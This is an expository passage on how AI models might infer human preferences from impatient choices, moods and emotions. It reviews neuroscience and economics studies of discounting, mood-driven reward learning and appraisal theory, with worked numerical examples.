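A single valuation can still go wrong if it leaves something out. Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014) propose in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* that the vmPFC computes an option's value and that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) can increase the weight of distant or abstract benefits in that value. The idea came from research on dieting. The dlPFC appeared to influence the vmPFC more strongly when successful dieters refused tasty but unhealthy food, but not in unsuccessful dieters.

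To see whether this extends to money, they scanned 27 people who each made 216 choices between $25 that day and $25 to $54 in 7 to 200 days. The left dlPFC was more active when people chose to wait, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person valued the delayed offer. A statistical model of the scans suggested that the dlPFC's influence on the vmPFC grew during choices, and grew further when people chose to wait. The vmPFC's influence on the dlPFC did not reliably change. Using the model's estimates, the researchers could tell with 71% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) whether a person discounted more or less steeply than average.

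Hare and colleagues openly report a weakness in their study. They had expected vmPFC activity to rise with the value of the delayed offer. It rose in many participants but fell in many others, and the two effects cancelled out across the group. A consistent value signal appeared only when they redefined value relative to the option each person usually chose. They had not planned this analysis, and they used it to locate the part of the vmPFC that they then studied.

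A larger study also connects these choices with brain regions linked to control. In *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, Ye and Wang (2023) analysed scans of 142 people choosing between $20 that day and a larger sum later. A computer program could tell from the scans whether people chose the sooner or later reward with 76% accuracy. It could also tell the 42 most impatient people from the 42 least impatient with 92% accuracy, relying mainly on regions linked to control, including the dlPFC. Leaving out everyone in the middle made this second task easier. The result doesn't show that activity in these regions makes people patient, since patient people may think about the offers differently.

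Stimulating the brain tests for a cause more directly. Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the left dlPFC, and people then made more impatient choices. This is probably the best piece of evidence that the region helps people wait. But Marson and Cona (2026), in *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, report that other researchers found the opposite effect when they inhibited the same area with a weak electric current.

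Marson and Cona tried to strengthen a brain rhythm in the dlPFC that earlier work had linked to less impulsive choices. Thirty-three people each attended two sessions a week apart, one with a 22 Hz alternating current passed across both sides of the region and one with a brief sham stimulation. The researchers expected the real current to make people more patient, but people discounted later rewards slightly more steeply with it than with the sham (p = 0.046). The p-value rose to 0.08 when they controlled for side effects and session order, and to 0.06 when they corrected for the number of tests. They concluded that the current probably had no effect on discounting. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

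The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) probably does help people wait, but researchers can't yet reliably make someone more patient by stimulating it. It also isn't clear that "control" is the right word for what it does. If the dlPFC shows little activity when someone takes the smaller, immediate reward, that person may have failed to resist it, or may not have thought the larger one was worth waiting for.

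### A taste, a lapse or a difficulty

Economists have usually treated the discount rate as a taste. On this view, someone who prefers 50 now cares less about what happens to her in five days, just as someone else might not care for spicy food. This describes a steep exponential discounter well, because her choices never contradict her plans. Preference reversals are harder to explain this way. The woman in the table prefers the 80 when she compares the rewards twenty days ahead, but prefers the 50 when it is available immediately. An AI could describe this as a taste that depends on the date, but it would still have to decide which date's preference to satisfy.

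If impatience is a failure of control, she wants the 80 throughout but gives in when the 50 comes close. People do sometimes act as if they expect to give in. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of people who put their savings in a Christmas account so they can't spend them in the summer. It would be odd for someone with a stable taste for early rewards to pay to remove their own options. But pigeons can also learn to commit themselves to the larger, later reward, so a commitment doesn't necessarily express a considered judgement about how to live.

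Impatience may also come from poor foresight. The woman might wait if she could picture the day the 80 arrives more clearly. To test this, Ciaramelli and colleagues asked participants, before some of the choices, to imagine something in their own lives that might happen at the time of the delayed payment. Both groups became more patient. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no discounting, the healthy participants' average score rose by 0.26 and the patients' by 0.17. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but the evidence that the prompts worked equally well for both was weak.

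The patients' improvement surprised the researchers, because people with this damage are usually poor at imagining their own futures. They suggest that the patients have trouble starting to imagine an event, and that the prompt gave them a starting point. The prompts may also have made the future more attractive as well as more vivid, because the researchers encouraged people to imagine pleasant events. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the prompts don't reliably help people with severe amnesia, who struggle to imagine detailed events at all. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) also supports the foresight explanation. In that study, researchers used magnetic stimulation on a region towards the back of the brain, and concluded that this region helps people wait by focusing them on their own future outcomes.

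Yet another possibility is that the woman cares about the future and can picture it, but finds it hard to work out what a delayed reward is worth. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson develop this idea in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). Suppose she doesn't discount at all, but can only estimate how much a future reward will be worth to her, and the variance of her error grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible estimator doesn't take a noisy estimate at face value. She moves it towards what she would have expected beforehand, and moves it further when it is noisier. If her prior expectation is zero, the value she perceives is on average

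perceived value = true value × s² / (s² + v × delay) = true value / (1 + (v/s²) × delay)

where s² is how much the values of rewards vary in general and v is the error variance that each day of delay adds. This is the hyperbolic function, with k equal to v/s². She looks exactly like an impatient person, although she gives her future self the same weight as her present one.

In *Complexity and Time* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea tested whether the difficulty of valuing delayed payments can make people look impatient. They asked people to value payments that involved no wait but shrank by a fixed percentage a certain number of times, which takes arithmetic similar to exponential discounting. People produced the same anomalies as in ordinary choices about delayed money, including apparent extreme impatience over short periods. Those who made these errors also tended to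 make similar ones when the delays were real. Since the first task involved no waiting, neither a taste for early rewards nor a failure of control can explain the errors people made in it. The finding is most persuasive for choices about money, because difficulty with arithmetic doesn't seem to be why a smoker takes the cigarette in front of her.

### When impatience is sensible

The woman may also take the 50 because she doubts that the 80 will ever come. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that this doubt can produce hyperbolic discounting even in someone who is not impatient.

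Suppose a promised reward has a constant chance of disappearing at each moment, which he calls the hazard and which the equations here write as λ. The chance that the reward survives a delay D is exp(−λD). If she knew λ, she would discount exponentially. But suppose she doesn't, and thinks that low hazards are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. The density of this distribution is (1/k) × exp(−λ/k). Her overall estimate of the chance that the reward survives is the average of exp(−λD) over all the hazards she considers possible:

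∫ exp(−λD) × (1/k) × exp(−λ/k) dλ, taken from 0 to infinity

= (1/k) × ∫ exp(−λ × (D + 1/k)) dλ

= (1/k) / (D + 1/k)

= 1 / (1 + kD)

With a mean hazard of 0.2 per day, she gives the 80 an even chance of surviving five days. Its expected value is 40, so she should take the 50 now if she wants the most money on average. The curve flattens at long delays because rewards with high hazards mostly disappear early. If a reward has lasted twenty days, its hazard was probably low all along, so her estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.04 per day.

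Sozou's formula is a problem for value modelling because Gabaix and Laibson derive the same formula from noisy estimates, and psychologists fit it without any derivation. An AI could therefore estimate k precisely and still be unable to distinguish between distrust, confusion and indifference to the future.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that the result doesn't explain why people change their minds. Suppose the woman chooses the 80 when the two rewards are 20 and 25 days away, and both offers are still open on day 20. By then she has good reason to think the hazard is low. She gives the 80 a five-in-six chance of lasting another five days, which makes it worth 66.7, so she should keep waiting. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that she should be even more determined to wait than before. In this example her preference is only as strong as before, because the 80 is worth a third more than the 50 on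 both dates, but she still doesn't switch.

The objection depends on a distinction that much of the literature blurs, between how people's patience varies with delay and whether they change their plans as time passes. In a typical experiment, people choose in one sitting between rewards at various delays. If they are impatient about near rewards and patient about distant ones, their choices fit a hyperbola. This doesn't show that the same person would abandon a plan as its date approached, and Sozou's account explains only the pattern across different choices.

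Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that the change of mind comes from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries should ripen soon and the more nourishing blackberries later, but either might ripen early. At first, the chance of an early harvest adds a lot to the blackberries' appeal. As days pass and nothing ripens, much of that chance disappears. The raspberries lose less appeal because they were due soon anyway.

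In an invented example, a woman must choose between a reward of 50 due in five days and one of 80 due in ten. Each has an 8% chance of arriving on any particular day before it is due, and a hazard of loss of 0.18 per day. At the start, Dasgupta and Maskin's formula values the 50 at 25.4 and the 80 at 32.3, so she is right to plan to wait for the 80. If nothing has arrived by the fifth day, the 50 is available and the 80 is worth 46, so she is right to switch to the 50. On Dasgupta and Maskin's account, evolution could have given animals and people urges that suit such situations. These urges would mislead someone whose reward had a fixed date.

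*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, November 2026) brought many such reasons under one rule. A person should wait while the reward is growing at a faster percentage rate than she discounts it, and take it when the two rates are equal. Suppose a reward grows by the same amount every day and she discounts by a constant 5% a day. On day 5 the reward is growing by 20% a day, so she should wait. By day 20 its growth has slowed to 5% a day, so she should take it. An observer who ignored the growth might think she had lost patience, although her discount rate never changed.

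Their analysis includes Sozou's formula as a special case. Spreading the possible hazards according to a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential one, gives

(1 + kD/n)^(−n)

When n is 1, this function is the hyperbola. As n grows, she considers a narrower range of hazards possible, and the function approaches exponential discounting.

The most important result for an AI is that slower growth in a reward and steeper discounting look the same in a person's choices. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so a person might seem more impatient about food than about money even if she discounted both at the same rate. Poverty can have a similar effect. Someone with barely enough to live on can't put off spending, so standard methods would give her a very high discount rate even if she cared about the future as much as anyone else.

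Tannira and Bettencourt acknowledge that they consider one person at a time, take the discount function as given in most of their examples, and do not derive the special weight on immediate rewards that β represents in the quasi-hyperbolic function. They also acknowledge that the risk of death alone gives discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe. They think that volatile rewards, the costs of waiting and closeness to subsistence could explain the gap, but they haven't measured how much each contributes. They describe impatience under such conditions as a rational response rather than a character defect. Their mathematics shows that impatience can be rational, but whether a particular person's impatience is rational depends on the risks she faces.

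### What an AI would infer from the same choice

Suppose an AI that helps a woman manage her money sees her take 50 today instead of 80 in five days. Each explanation for her choice would lead the AI to a different conclusion about her, and each suggests something that would probably change it.

| Reading of the choice | What the AI would infer | What should lead her to wait |
|---|---|---|
| A taste | She cares less about Friday than about today | A larger payment on Friday |
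| A failure of control | She values the 80 more but gave in to the 50 | Committing herself in advance |
| Poor foresight | She would want the 80 if she could picture Friday clearly | A prompt to imagine Friday |
| Difficulty in computing value | She may care about Friday as much as today | Help in working out what the 80 is worth to her |
| A response to risk | She doubts that the 80 will come, or can't afford to wait for it | A guarantee, or a loan until Friday |

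More than one row may apply to her. She might distrust the offer a little and also find it hard to value, and her reasons may differ when she decides whether to smoke. Under the risk reading, the AI also needs to know something about her circumstances, because taking the smaller reward now is sensible if the payer is unreliable but costly if the payer is a bank.

The AI's mistakes would harm her to different degrees. If it mistook a lapse in self-control for a preference, it would help her spend money she had meant to save. If it mistook a response to risk for a lapse, it might lock her savings away to protect her, and she could not pay the rent on Wednesday.

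## How do emotions and moods change choices?

A woman choosing between a reward of 50 today and one of 80 on Friday may be hungry, elated or still angry about a phone call. Any of these states might change what she picks, but a discount function predicts the same choice in all of them. If an AI ignores her state, it will treat the choices she made in a bad week as evidence of what she wants in general.

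An *emotion* is a brief reaction to an event, such as fright at a car horn. A *mood* lasts longer and sums up many events. Wang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, note that moods can last for hours, days or weeks, although laboratory studies usually follow them over minutes. Bodily states such as hunger, tiredness or craving a cigarette depend on the condition of the body, so good news does not end hunger the way a meal does. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and some researchers group fear with hunger. All of these states have an *affective valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they feel.

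### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, worked out how people's feelings follow from a series of small wins and losses. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble, with prizes of up to £3. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, on what became a scale from 0 to 100. This equation fitted their ratings best:

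happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ × Σ d^(t−j) × CR(j) + w₂ × Σ d^(t−j) × EV(j) + w₃ × Σ d^(t−j) × RPE(j)

Here t is the current trial, and each sum runs over every trial j up to that point. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, if she gambled instead. RPE is the gamble's prediction error, its payout minus EV. w₀ is the baseline, and the other weights set how much each kind of event matters to her. The decay factor d, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

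All three weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values, so the same prize can produce different amounts of happiness. Suppose a woman's happiness rises by 4 points per pound of expected value and 6 points per pound of prediction error. If she gambles on £2 or nothing, the expected value is £1, and winning the £2 adds 4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10 points. If she gambles on £4 or £2, the expected value is £3, and getting the £2 adds only 4 × 3 + 6 × (−1) = 6 points.

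Expecting a good result was pleasant in itself. Rutledge and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 21 people in which they hid the results of about half the gambles. Better gambles made people happier even when they didn't learn the result. Total earnings mattered much less. In the scanner, participants' initial £20 grew to an average of £28.51, while their average happiness went from 60 to 54, a change that was not statistically significant.

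On average, the equation explained about 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. The same pattern appeared in a phone game with 18,420 players. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck et al., 2021) reports a preregistered replication. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists it as mostly confirming the results.

Whether the size of the reward belongs in the equation is less certain. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, people had to learn their chances of winning. An equation based on the estimated chance of winning and how surprising each win or loss was explained 58% of the variation in happiness when the chances were stable and 62% when they changed. An equation based on expected values and reward prediction errors, which depend on reward size, explained 43% and 48%. But simply counting recent wins and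 losses worked about as well as the best equation, so the results don't clearly show that learning is what matters.

The weights also differ between people, and these differences can correlate with their choices. Wang and colleagues gave a similar task to 83 adolescent inpatients with mood or anxiety disorders and 118 healthy adolescents. The 58 patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour gambled more than the others, and guaranteed rewards had less effect on their happiness. Within this group, those whose happiness responded least to guaranteed rewards tended to gamble more. This correlation doesn't show that the weaker response caused the gambling.

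### How mood affects learning

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, modelled the influence of mood on how people experience rewards. In the notation of Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, their formula is

perceived reward = reward × γ^mood

Mood runs from −1 to +1 and is a running average of recent prediction errors, so pleasant surprises raise it and disappointments lower it. The constant γ sets how strongly mood changes the way rewards feel to a particular person. With γ at 1.5, a reward of 10 feels like about 11.8 when mood is +0.4 and 8.5 when it is −0.4. With γ at 1, mood makes no difference. With γ below 1, a good mood makes rewards feel smaller, much as finding a coin might feel trivial just after winning the lottery.

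People in the model learn from the perceived reward:

new value = old value + η × (perceived reward − old value)

The learning rate η sets how much each experience changes the estimate. Suppose a woman has correctly learned that a café is worth 10 to her, and η is 0.1. One visit at a mood of +0.4 raises her estimate to about 10.2. If her mood stays there for ten visits, the estimate reaches about 11.1. When her mood then returns to neutral, the coffee feels worth 10 again, and she is disappointed because she expected more. This lowers her mood and makes the next coffee feel worse than it is.

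Eldar and Niv simulated 500 identical rewards of 10. The learned value settled at 10 when γ was 1, but when γ was 1.2, both mood and the learned value kept swinging. They suggest that this kind of loop may contribute to unstable moods, including those in bipolar disorder.

In a test of the effect on real people, 56 participants learned which slot machines paid out 25 cents most often. A wheel of fortune then gave half of them $7 and took $7 from the other half. Everyone went on to play two more games with new machines. In a final round, they chose between machines that had the same odds but came from different games, without seeing any results.

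The effect depended on how prone people were to unstable moods, as measured by a questionnaire. Among people with high scores, those who won the $7 preferred machines they first played after the draw, and those who lost preferred machines they first played before it. People with low scores showed no such bias. The draw did not change anyone's estimates of how often each machine paid out, which fits the idea that mood changed how good the wins felt rather than how frequent they seemed.

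The evidence is fairly thin, since the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) in each of the two groups. Eldar and Niv also acknowledge that the surprise could have changed people's mood and their perception of rewards separately, without mood causing the bias. Some later studies don't measure mood. Lavín and colleagues, for example, calculated it from the rewards their 22 participants received.

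A person's γ may not be constant either. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, people faced a similar wheel on the first and seventh days. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, made positive mood affect what people learned. An AI that had estimated someone's γ before she started taking SSRIs might need to estimate it again.

### Why a biased memory might be useful

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that mood's distortion of rewards helps a learner when rewards from different sources rise and fall together. After a wet spring, an animal may find more fruit than it expected on one tree after another. Learning about each tree separately would be slower than necessary, because the wet spring affected them all. A good mood makes each new fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster.

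A good mood can also help when an increase in rewards predicts a further increase. If fruit is becoming more plentiful because summer is coming, an animal that slightly overrates today's fruit will predict tomorrow's more accurately. In autumn, a low mood helps the animal lower its expectations as quickly as the supply falls. Eldar and colleagues call this direction of change *momentum*, and show that a formula for mood's effect on perceived rewards follows from assuming that the animal statistically estimates both the average reward and its momentum.

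The slot-machine experiment doesn't test this theory of what moods are for. The wheel of fortune result had nothing to do with the machines, so letting the resulting mood affect how people judged them was a mistake. A promotion might be different, because it could mean that other things are about to improve. An AI would therefore need to know whether the events behind a person's mood were relevant to her later choices before it treated the mood's influence as an error.

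### Mood and risky choices

Mood can also affect a choice directly, without changing what anyone has learned. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, combined a general-knowledge quiz with a grip task. They manipulated mood by making the quiz easier or harder and by sometimes marking wrong answers as correct. After each question, participants could accept or decline a challenge to squeeze a handle with just the right force. The possible gain, possible loss and difficulty varied. Participants knew that the quiz had no effect on the challenge, and they didn't find out how well they had squeezed.

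Correct answers put people in a better mood, but had no detectable effect on their confidence about the grip test. When they were in a better mood, they accepted more challenges than the stakes and the difficulty would predict. Vinckier and colleagues describe the value of accepting roughly as

value = p × k_gain × gain − (1 − p) × k_loss × loss

where p is the person's estimated chance of success and the two k's are the weights she gives to gains and losses. In a third experiment they scanned 23 people without asking about mood, and estimated it from brain activity just before each choice. More activity in the vmPFC went with a larger weight on gains. More activity in the anterior insula, a region that often responds to unpleasant events, went with a larger weight on losses.

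Overall, acceptance was only about 4 percentage points higher at the highest estimated mood than at the lowest, but the difference was about 15 points for choices that were not already close to certain. The same change in mood can matter more when a choice is close. Suppose a woman has an even chance of success, and a good mood raises her weight on gains from 1 to 1.1 and lowers her weight on losses from 1 to 0.9. The value of a challenge with €3 to win and €3 to lose rises from 0 to 0.30, which may be enough to make her accept. The value of a challenge with €5 to win and €1 to lose rises from 2 to 2.30, but she would probably have accepted it anyway.

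Other findings are less consistent. In *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, people played a gambling task at home and rated their mood daily. Those with more unstable moods chose more randomly, but there was no clear effect on their sensitivity to losses. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* links stress to stronger learning from losses in one task but not in another. An AI could represent the more random choices by lowering β in the Boltzmann formula. To represent Vinckier and colleagues' result, it would have to let the weights on gains and losses vary with mood, because a model with only random error would miss that effect.

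### Do feelings reinforce choices?

People tend to repeat actions that earn them money. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues asked in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (July 2026) whether the feeling that comes with the money also affects whether people repeat an action. They first had to establish what produces the feeling, so they compared three theories.

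According to the reward theory, people feel better the more they get, so a large raise is more pleasant than a small one. In the prediction error theory, feelings depend on how the result compares with what people expected. An employee who expected a promotion may be sad to keep her old job, while a colleague who expected to lose his job is delighted to keep it. In the counterfactual comparison theory, feelings depend on how the result compares with what another choice would have brought. An investor might be annoyed by a modest profit if the shares she turned down have soared.

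These theories are hard to test separately because all of them predict that more money feels better. Parr and colleagues compared how several factors affected people's ratings. Suppose each extra dollar a woman receives raises her rating by 3 points, and each extra dollar she expected lowers it by 2. The prediction error theory requires these effects to be equal and opposite, so it can explain the 2-point drop but only 2 points of the 3-point rise. The remaining point supports the reward theory.

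Their first study recruited 101 students and kept 79 after data quality checks. The students chose between pairs of abstract images, each of which led to wins or losses of up to $5. After choosing, they saw the results for both images. On two thirds of the 126 trials, they rated how pleasant they felt, either after choosing or after seeing the results.

The second study recruited 191 people online and kept 120 of them. Every result was a win or loss of $2, and the odds drifted over time. Participants rated how a particular image or result had made them feel, instead of how they felt in general. The table gives the estimated share of the pattern in people's ratings that each theory explained.

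| Theory | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18% | 71% |
| Prediction error | 50% | 4% |
| Counterfactual comparison | 24% | 9% |

All three theories contributed in both studies, but in very different proportions. Parr and colleagues think the wording of the question probably caused the difference, because asking how a $2 win made someone feel draws attention to the $2. A system that asks users to rate each answer or product might therefore learn about different things than a system that asks how they are feeling. The tasks also differed, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

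To find out whether feelings affect later choices, the researchers gave each image two running averages. One, Q, tracked the money it had paid, and the other, A, tracked how people had felt about the results. The probability of choosing image a over image b was

P(a) = σ( β_Q × (Q_a − Q_b) + β_A × (A_a − A_b) + a term for repeating recent choices )

where σ turns the total into a probability. Both averages predicted choices in both studies, although money had the stronger effect. But feelings depended heavily on money, so A might only have been picking up some influence of money that Q had missed.

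The third study, which kept 323 of 421 students, dealt with this problem by separating the two. Each trial began with a win or loss of $2 shown in a box. The student then chose an image and had an even chance of receiving the amount in the box or the image's own result, which was a gain of 5 cents, nothing, or a loss of 5 cents. Getting 5 cents feels worse after missing out on $2 than after escaping a loss of $2. But the amount in the box was unrelated to how good the image was, and all the images had the same odds.

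Students felt worse about an image's result when the box had offered a gain, and they were then less likely to choose that image again. The box's effect was small compared with the effect of the image's own result (0.07 against 0.47, in log-odds). When Parr and colleagues simulated the task without the influence of feelings, the box's effect disappeared. Even the part of students' ratings that the model could not explain helped to predict their later choices. In this study, feelings had a somewhat stronger effect than money.

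Perhaps the students were only comparing each result with the box, and that comparison shaped both their ratings and their choices. Parr and colleagues reply that a comparison which changes how someone feels is already part of an emotional response. That makes their conclusion partly a matter of definition. The dispute matters less for value modelling, because on either account a person can come to avoid a good option after meeting it at a disappointing moment. An investor might prefer a share that earned her 3% in a slump to one that earned her 3% in a boom, and an AI that looked only at her returns would have trouble explaining her preference.

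Parr and colleagues acknowledge that the relative strength of money and feelings changed from study to study. The sums were also small, and a few cents on a screen probably don't produce feelings as strong as a quarrel or a bereavement does.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

Hunger and craving also make planning harder, because people have to plan for times when they will be in a different state. The economist George Loewenstein argues that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how strongly a "hot" state such as hunger, fear or sexual arousal will affect them, and that people in a hot state have trouble imagining what they will want when it passes. He calls this an *empathy gap* within a single person because it resembles the difficulty of understanding how someone else feels.

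*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment on curiosity by Loewenstein and colleagues. Participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after the questions had made them curious. The people who chose early had apparently not foreseen how much they would want the answers.

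Read and van Leeuwen then tested the idea with food. They asked 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to arrive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Some people chose in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and others chose just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of these same two times, which made four groups of 50.

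People's snack choices for the following week depended partly on how hungry they would be when the snacks arrived, so they took some account of how they would feel. But people who were hungry when they chose also picked more unhealthy snacks than those who had just eaten, which should not have happened if they could predict their wants perfectly. The experiment relied on the time of day to make people hungry, so tiredness in the late afternoon may have contributed.

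When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let people change their choices, and many more picked something unhealthy than had a week earlier. This happened even when people were as hungry as they had been when they first chose, so an empathy gap can't fully explain it. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which can reverse a choice even between two snacks that arrive together. In their example, fruit gives a benefit of 25 at once and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 at once and 100 later. If any delay halves a benefit, chocolate is worth 150 and fruit 125 when the snacks are available immediately. A week ahead, all the benefits are delayed, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100.

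*The Hungry Lens* (March and Gluth, 2025) provides more evidence that hunger affects immediate choices. The experiment tested 70 people twice, once hungry and once after a protein shake. Participants chose between foods shown with a picture and a nutritional score. When hungry, they chose the tastier food over the healthier one more often and spent a larger share of their time looking at the pictures rather than the scores. Hunger did not change their reported mood, which is a good reason for an AI to represent hunger and mood separately. March and Gluth preregistered their main predictions. They did not ask anyone to choose for a future state, so the experiment doesn't replicate the empathy gap.

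In their analysis, attention explained part of the effect of hunger. A hungry person's order at six in the evening may therefore mean that she cares less about her health at that hour, or that she cares just as much but didn't look at the label.

### Which effects last?

Some of these influences end when the state does. Crisps lose the extra appeal that hunger gave them once a person has eaten, and in Vinckier and colleagues' experiment, the extra weight participants gave to gains rose and fell with their mood over a few minutes. Choices made in these states can still have lasting consequences, as when a hungry shopper buys a week's food, but her preferences after dinner may be the same as before she got hungry.

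Learned values can outlast the mood that distorted them. By the third game in Eldar and Niv's experiment, the wheel of fortune no longer had a significant effect on how people felt, but it still affected which machines the moodier participants preferred in the final round. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* describes experiments with a similar wheel, in which differences in preference appeared 24 and 48 hours after learning. The wheel draw had not significantly changed how well people learned which options paid out more often.

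How long such a mark lasts probably depends on whether the person tries the option again. Suppose a woman's favourite restaurant is worth 10 to her and its rival is worth 9.9, with γ at 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, as before. If she visits the rival in a good mood of +0.4, its learned value rises to about 10.07 and she starts going there instead. After six visits in a neutral mood, the mistake is corrected and she returns to her favourite. But if she visits the favourite in a bad mood of −0.4, its learned value falls to about 9.85. She switches to the rival, and because she doesn't return, nothing corrects the mistake. A bad mood could therefore leave a longer-lasting mark than a good one.

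The lasting change in these experiments is to people's estimates of a particular machine, image or shape. None of the experiments tested whether a mood can change the values behind such estimates, such as how much a person cares about her health or her friends. The woman who avoids her old favourite restaurant still wants a good dinner, but is now wrong about where to get one. An AI could not correct for her mistake by adjusting for her mood when she books a table, because the mistake came from her mood on her last visit.

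## Is an emotion a distortion of a person's values or evidence of them?

A brother and sister inherit their mother's piano. He finds a buyer who will pay £1,000 and offers his sister £300 of it. She angrily refuses, and he can't sell without her consent. An AI that helps the sister with her affairs has to decide how her anger should affect its model of what she wants.

### Three places for anger in a model

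The AI could treat the anger as an error in her planner, in which case she wants the £300 but anger pushes her towards refusing it. It could instead model the anger as a temporary change in her reward function, just as hunger makes crisps more appealing. While she is angry, denying her brother his £700 is worth something to her. Or it could treat the anger as evidence of what she values. People get angry about things that matter to them, so she probably cared about something besides the £300, such as an equal share.

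Suppose each £100 is worth 1 unit to her, so that accepting is worth 3 and refusing is worth 0. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will refuse only 5% of the time when calm. If anger adds 5 to the exponent for refusing, she will refuse 88% of the time. That 5 could be a bias in her planner or a real satisfaction in her reward function. Both predict the same choices, so no record of her choices would show which is right. But if the 5 is an error, refusing left her 3 units worse off, and if it is a reward, refusing left her 2 units better off. An assistant that assumed an error might hold back her reply until she had calmed down, while one that assumed a reward would send it.

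On the evidence reading, anger need not affect her choice at all. Suppose getting the smaller share of something they both own is always worth −6 to her. Accepting is then worth −3, and she will refuse 95% of the time whether she is angry or not. Her anger comes from the same value that made her refuse, and the assistant should ask her brother for £500. This reading also predicts that she will turn down the same £300 next week, whereas the other two predict that she will probably take it.

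An emotion can be both a distortion of a person's values and evidence of them. Russell's example of the mother who slaps her child is a plausible case. If the child had just run into the road, her anger would both explain an action she regrets and be good evidence that she cares about the child's safety. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, point out that models of how people understand one another have had to explain every action as either rational or noise. Adding emotions would give such models a cause for some actions that look irrational.

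### Appraisal theory, forwards and backwards

To use anger as evidence, an AI needs an account of what makes people angry. According to *appraisal theory*, emotions arise when people evaluate events against their goals and expectations. They judge, for example, whether they got what they wanted, who caused the event, how likely it was and whether they could influence it. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, similarly ties emotions to rewards and punishments. On his account, missing out on a reward tends to produce anger if the person can still do something about it and sadness if they can't. The sister can still block the sale, but if her brother had already sold the piano and spent the money, she might have been sad instead of angry.

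Appraisals predict emotions fairly well. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which a program received people's ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real events. Choosing among 14 emotions, the program matched the one the person had reported for 51% of the events, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

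If goals and events together produce emotions, an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can work back to the goals. Psychologists call this *reverse appraisal*. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write it as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | emotion, event) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, event) × P(beliefs, desires)

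Suppose the AI has two hypotheses about the sister. Either she wants a larger share of the money, or she wants to keep the piano. Both predict that she will refuse £300, so her refusal leaves them at 50% each. The next day the buyer pulls out. The AI thinks she would be disappointed with probability 0.7 if she wanted more money, but only 0.2 if she wanted the piano. She is disappointed, and the probability that she wanted more money becomes

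(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%

If she had not been disappointed, the probability would have fallen to 27%. Her feelings helped distinguish two hypotheses that her choice alone could not. But the result is only as accurate as the 0.7 and 0.2, which the AI must still obtain from some source.

### How people infer goals from feelings

One source is how people reason about each other. In 2015 Ong and colleagues studied this with a game in which the player's goal was obvious. A stick figure spun a wheel with three cash prizes, and 100 people rated how strongly he would feel each of eight emotions. Their ratings depended on how much he won and on how that compared with the wheel's average payout. They expected a disappointing result to affect him more than an equally large pleasant surprise.

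Another 122 people saw the figure's emotions but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. Ong and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the earlier group's ratings and predicted these judgements with a correlation of 0.81. The judgements of one half of the 122 people correlated with those of the other half at 0.90, so the model came close to the highest correlation anyone could expect. But these people already knew that the figure wanted money, and were using its emotions to infer an event.

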